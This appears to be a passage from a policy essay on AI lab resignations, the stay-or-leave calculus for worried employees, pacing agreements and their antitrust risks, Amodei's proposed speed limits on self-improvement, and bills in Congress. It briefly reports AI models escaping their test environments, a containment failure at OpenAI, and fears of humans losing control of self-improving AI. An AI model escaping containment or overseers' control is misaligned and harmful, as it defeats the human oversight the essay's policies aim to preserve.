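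| Amodei's position | He had signed the July statement on pacing | He published a detailed plan |

 

The calls for action in Congress are the effect most attributable to Coxon. His colleagues' public statements replied directly to his post, so they probably would not have come that week without it either. By contrast, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while". Anthropic had also announced before the resignation that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) noted.

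The resignation's effect on Amodei's essay is the hardest to judge. He had the same worries in July, and he did not give the resignation as a reason for writing. Few chief executives write a detailed plan for their industry from scratch in four days. But he could easily have published a draft sooner, or made it bolder, once his own staff were telling the public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. If he did, Coxon deserves a little of the credit for what came out of the essay, including METR's place inside Anthropic. Dated drafts would settle the question, but nobody has published any.

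### Why this departure spread further

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's drew about a million in its first 48 hours. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry over data centres. Polls moved from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, just after Sharma left. By September, 64 percent of Americans in one survey did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77 percent worried about their electricity bills. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon attributed his reach to "a question of timing" and pointed to the models that had recently escaped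 from their test environments.

Timing can't fully explain the political response to Coxon's warning. The July statement on pacing also followed the Hugging Face attack, when data centres were already unpopular, yet Lichtenberg found that the statement produced no comparable response. Its signatories made a mild, technical request, whereas Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, which needs no explanation. A serving team leader at his old company also confirmed that people there believed it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger's support made the warning vastly more explosive.

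Some preparation helped too. Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thinks this looked like a well-run campaign, but he also thinks nobody involved expected the result.

Luck probably explains the rest. Suppose that each person who shares a post leads r others to share it, on average. One original share produces 1/(1 − r) shares in total, which is 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. A 10 percent increase in people's readiness to pass on a warning can therefore lead to ten times as many shares. Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on such cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's 150 million views don't make him more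 likely to be right than Sharma or Leike.

Lambert believes Coxon acted in good faith but considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He fears the episode will lead enthusiasts for faster AI to dismiss all safety concerns as hysteria, including those about cyberattacks, which he shares.

### Joining, staying or leaving

Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left, and most agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He told TIME that they stayed because they had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

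Career advisers have tried to say when that is a good reason. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the careers charity 80,000 Hours substantially revised in August 2024, summarises its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research or protecting model weights, which can be worthwhile even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, from pretraining to marketing, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders, because the main effect of these jobs is to speed up development. 80,000 Hours discloses, as a possible conflict of interest, that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

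The charity doesn't think hoping to change a company's culture should be a major reason to join. The company may change the employee instead. Someone whose friends and income all come from one lab can gradually stop seeing its risks, and unvested shares make it expensive to quit over any remaining doubts. The charity therefore advises people to keep savings and friends outside the company and to be ready to quit. An employee could also write down in advance what would make them leave, for much the same reason that companies publish capability thresholds.

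Harsher critics think worried people should never join a frontier lab, even to do safety research. They argue that a lab will favour whatever safety work helps it to sell or scale up its models. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI easier to control, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. The critics also say that the presence of safety staff falsely reassures recruits, politicians and the staff themselves that somebody has the danger under control. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research can speed up AI, but guesses that much of it still reduces risk on balance.

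Critics also doubt the case for staying to raise the alarm later. Companies share their most sensitive information only with senior people, and a whistleblower can usually speak out only once. There may also never be one unmistakable moment to act, so someone waiting for better evidence could wait until it was too late.

Hubinger is a good counterexample to part of this. His words carried weight in September because he had stayed long enough to lead alignment science at Anthropic, but he might not have spoken if Coxon hadn't resigned. Neither his staying nor Coxon's leaving would have had the same effect alone, so it is a mistake to ask whether worried people in general should stay or go. What those who stay are willing to say matters more. The argument about cover is strongest against people who stay and say nothing, but it also applies to those who leave politely. Sutskever praised OpenAI's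 leaders when he left, so his departure gave outsiders no reason to trust the company less.

### Who takes the empty desk

People who stay often say that if they left, someone less careful would take the job. The strength of that argument depends on how much of their work the successor would do.

Suppose a researcher adds A to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and removes S by making the company safer. The successor would supply a fraction r of the speed and a fraction q of the safety. Leaving then lowers the risk by

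(1 − r) × A − (1 − q) × S

and raises it if the result is negative. Here are some invented values, in arbitrary units of risk:

| Who leaves | A | S | r | q | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher who is hard to replace | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Risk falls by 4 |
| Pretraining researcher who is easy to replace | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | Risk rises by 0.5 |
| Safety researcher with an equally worried successor | 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Risk rises by 0.4 |
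| Safety researcher with an unconcerned successor | 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Risk rises by 4.6 |

The pretraining researcher should leave if the successor would do less than 90 percent as much to speed up the work. That percentage is hard to estimate, and it is easy to choose the convenient answer. Someone who assumes that a successor would do all of the harm (r = 1) and none of the good (q = 0) will conclude that they should stay in any job, however dangerous. If a successor would do just as much harm and just as much good, neither staying nor leaving achieves anything.

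80,000 Hours doubts that r is close to 1. A company that offers someone a job presumably thinks they will do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that labs are short of talented people. Also, if Anthropic fills a vacancy with a researcher from OpenAI, OpenAI then has a vacancy, and the field is still one person short until somebody joins from outside it.

Where the person goes next matters for the same reason. If the pretraining researcher moves to a rival and contributes just as much there, while a newcomer to the field does 90 percent of the old job, the total acceleration rises from 10 to 19. A safety researcher who changes labs, as Leike did, takes most of S along. Coxon said he was leaving the industry and hoped to write about where AI is heading, or perhaps to work for an auditor. The formula leaves out the benefit of such work and of the warning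 itself, which in his case was probably much larger than Anthropic's loss of his labour.

That labour may have been unusually easy to replace. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. If the team succeeds, r will rise for everyone who does Coxon's old job, and researchers who resign in the hope of slowing a lab will slow it less each year.

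## Slowing down together and asking for law

A researcher who resigns slows one lab slightly, and a chief executive who pauses work slows it for a few weeks, while rivals carry on. If every leading company had to slow down, none would fall behind the others by doing so, and a worried insider would no longer have to choose between caution and staying at the frontier.

| Form | How it works | What it needs |
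|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | A company announces that it will slow down if its rivals do | A way to check on the rivals |
| Agreement between companies | Rivals accept the same limits | Checks, and probably legal permission |
| Merger or assistance clause | A company stops competing and helps the leader | A leader it trusts |
| Legislation | A government imposes the limits | Votes, and an agency able to enforce them |

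Only a chief executive or board can commit a company to a promise, agreement or merger, but any employee can ask for a law.

### Slowing down if others do

In a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The institute wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

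A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do has no obligation until they slow down. If every lab makes this promise and none can check the others, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and tens of thousands of people signed it. No lab paused, and Felstead's explanation is that none was confident the others would follow.

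The checks wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose two equally matched companies compete in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and each generation of AI models is a new race. If both keep to full safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A company that secretly cuts its safety level to about 0.82 raises its payoff by 0.044, to 0.544. If its rival finds out and the agreement collapses, each company's payoff in the next race falls by 0.25, to 0.25. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 0.044/0.25, or about 18 percent, so inspectors who caught one cheat in five would be enough to deter it.

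The threat of punishment won't keep a company to an agreement if it thinks the next model will settle the race for good, because its rivals would have no later chance to punish it. People who expect recursive self-improvement soon may well think this. An agreement is probably easier to keep if companies make it while they still expect to compete for several more generations of models.

Anthropic could also make its own half of a bargain enforceable without waiting for a rival. In a forum discussion of *When AI Builds Itself*, the institute's essay, one reader suggested a way to do this, though with a fanciful sum: anyone who gave the company $100 billion within a week could sue it if it broke or changed its safety policy in the next five years.

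### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Two American labs that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade.

In an antitrust case, a court first has to decide whether the companies agreed to slow down. A company that slows down by its own choice has made no agreement, even if it hopes others will copy it. If there was an agreement, the court then decides how to judge it. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into this group. A joint pause looks much like one of these, because the companies agree not to develop or sell something.

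A safety argument may fail even under the rule of reason. An American engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. A lab that blamed competition for making AI dangerous would make a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a frontier AI lab, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

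Much safety cooperation is less risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. An article in Lawfare adds that companies face more uncertainty when they share unreleased models or proprietary safety research.

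| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to slow down | Low |
| Share safety findings or warnings about threats | Fairly low |
| Share unreleased models or proprietary research | Uncertain |
| Each hire the same auditor, which can order pauses | Substantial, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Agree directly to pause | High |
| Obey a law that requires a pause | Very low |

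The shared auditor comes from a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other companies pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. But the features that make such a scheme credible also make it easier to attack in court, because firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating are good evidence that competitors made an agreement.

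Amodei's first pacing essay led to a lawsuit within six days. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs had no leaked documents and relied on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat the essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

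*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. But they cite the staff statement of July 2026 as an early sign of coordination, although its signatories were asking for government support. The suit may well fail, since agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is very different from agreeing which company will delay which model. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage similar statements.

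Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Federal agencies could promise not to sue, or issue guidance applying the rule of reason to safety agreements. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors, which could produce such guidance. But the agencies' promises would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, so only Congress could give companies full protection.

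A law requiring every lab to stop at a defined threshold would largely remove the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American antitrust law also generally protects competitors who petition the government together, so rival labs can jointly request a law imposing a six-week delay even if they cannot safely agree on that delay themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

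The labs already have an organisation for the safer kinds of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research and publishes guidance on testing and safety policies. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats and worrying capabilities.

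The forum gives a safety researcher a legitimate way to warn rivals about a danger before they encounter it. But it doesn't coordinate training schedules and cannot order a member to stop.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a much more radical promise in its Charter of April 2018. It would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

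In the race model, this would help more than almost anything else, because a company with nobody to race chooses full safety.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. Its own leaders decide whether a rival is careful enough, close enough and ahead, and doubting any one of these is enough for them to carry on. When leads last only a few months, it is easy to deny that anyone is clearly ahead. Karpf thought in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning, but for the clause to be used, OpenAI's leaders would have to agree and then explain to investors and staff why the company should give up its business.

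The Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which would need the rival's consent. A merger between two of the few leading labs would also invite an antitrust investigation. OpenAI probably came closest to such an agreement in November 2023, when its directors approached Anthropic about a merger without success, but they were fighting Altman for control of the company at the time.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

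Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 set out a three-step plan. The first step was to let in embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps could happen in a different order.

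He proposed several levels of international agreement, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a limit on how fast AI improves itself, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

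His second essay, on 30 November, turned the plan into principles for an American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine models and could block both training and release.
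- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz quotes both points and strongly agrees with them.

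Amodei suggests that the waiting period, or "speed limit", be 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

A wait of w days does not delay the next model by w days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/g)

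| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps only modestly, and the most effect when each model could rapidly build the next. That is a sensible way to prevent runaway self-improvement. Its weak point is the definition of a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the rule by advancing in many small steps, none significant on its own, unless the agency measured them together.

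### What Anthropic has done, and what the others have done

Besides the 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next model, Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A hundred people would be less than 2 percent of the roughly 5,600 who listed Anthropic as their employer in July, but senior capability researchers are much harder to replace than most employees, so moving them could slow the company disproportionately.

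Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed the September plan, and Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". OpenAI did pause later that month, but in response to a containment failure. Musk's company and Google DeepMind appear to have announced no comparable delay. Constantin reports that on 29 November, a day before Amodei asked for a limit on AI improving AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

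Nobody could measure an industry-wide slowdown by early December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appeared the same month. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting text about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. The releases and METR's figure show how fast development had been, but neither would reveal a very recent change, because the figure covers most of the year and models released in November may owe much to work done before September.

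### What the companies lobby for

A chief executive who wants a law can have the company's lobbyists ask for it tomorrow. Lobbying doesn't slow the company down unless the law passes, and then its rivals have to slow down too. It is therefore a better test of a leader's sincerity than a pause, which can make the company lose its lead.

OpenAI has both supported and opposed regulation. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency to license powerful models. The next year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI now calls for mandatory national requirements. This fits its 2024 argument, but for years the federal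 rules it preferred did not exist, so opposing a state bill meant relying on voluntary promises to control its largest risks.

Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047. After legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a weaker successor that became law. OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53 and wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

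Anthropic's draft AI bill fell short of what its chief executive had called for in June. On 16 October Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

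| Issue | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Blocking a model | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block training and release |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

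The backlash may have persuaded Anthropic to ask for more. Or the draft may have reflected what the company's lobbyists thought Congress would pass, while the essay described what Amodei would like. The next draft will show which explanation is right, if it becomes public.

AI companies and their leaders also fund both sides of the political fight over AI regulation. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife used their own money to help fund Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million and opposes many state AI laws. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. An OpenAI employee who believes the company's statements about safety could reasonably ask why its president is helping to defeat politicians who want to regulate it.

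### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | What could change for an insider |
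|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A safety researcher's evidence could support a government order to block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The chief executive would no longer have the last word on a launch |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models unintentionally do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A chief executive could slow down knowing that rivals must too |

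The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Even if Congress acted quickly, companies would still be relying on their own restraint throughout the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could become capable of causing a catastrophe.

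Success is also unlikely to come quickly. The draft has one Republican backer. President Trump, who could veto any of the three, rejected the industry's calls for regulation in September and attributed efforts to limit AI to a "conspiracy".

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. He argues that each proposal favours Anthropic and that the company will revise any that gets in its way. He compares evaluators without legal backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

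The best reply to Karpf is legislation. In November, Amodei asked for much of what Karpf found missing, including government power over models and continued liability. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) similarly wants Congress to require incident reports, guarantee auditors access and set binding standards for risky internal tests. Carson is not neutral, because he helps lead Public First, the organisation behind the political group that Anthropic funded. Karpf's worry about who writes the rules still applies, since Anthropic is drafting bills as well as asking for them.

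### Do warnings protect the market leader?

Trump's officials suspect a commercial motive. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the exemption as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

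In a post archived by The Code, Anthropic's side replies that the company favours rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller competitors. The post cites the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and says Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models but not those catching up. SB 53 does place its heaviest duties on the largest companies, but the claim that it completely exempts smaller ones is overstated, because its whistleblower rules also cover some of them.

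If every company slows by the same fraction, the leader keeps its lead, as the critics suspect. If only the leaders slow, a less careful company can catch up, which Anthropic has always given as its reason for not stopping alone. A rule could avoid both problems by applying the same safety requirements to any company whose model reaches a fixed level of capability. Challengers could then catch up to that level but would have to meet the requirements before going past it.

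### Will China wait?

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he wants tighter export controls on chips to slow China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

How long American companies can wait depends on the size of their lead over China. Amodei puts it at no more than 6 to 12 months. But Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, three generations under a 90-day wait would set American companies back about 90 days, which is half of a six-month lead and all of a three-month one. Raschka's comparison leaves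 out the stronger models that American labs have not released, so the real gap may be wider. Still, a long series of waits would eventually require either effective export controls or China's cooperation.

The United States and China have cooperated a little. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This falls far short of an agreed limit on the pace of AI development, but governments would need a channel like it to ask each other about suspected breaches of such a limit.

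### Is slower enough?

For people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations, a 14-day wait for each would delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

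Häggström assumes that researchers make no progress during the waits. If they keep using the previous model, and each new model would make them 1.5 times as fast, the time gained is only about 28 days. That makes his objection stronger than he presented it. Under the 90-day rule that Amodei wants in law, the time gained would be about six months.

Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The deeper disagreement is about whether companies can build AI safely, which he believes they can. A few extra months for safety work could be valuable if careful engineering can make the risk very small. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, building one six months later changes little unless people use the time to decide to stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* offers some hope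 that they could, since political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

Häggström also asks why Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. At a speed-up of 1.5 times, moving from 14 to 90 days would set the company back about 25 more days per generation, which is less than the six weeks it has just given up voluntarily. It could follow its own proposed law for at least one model and let its embedded evaluators confirm that it did.
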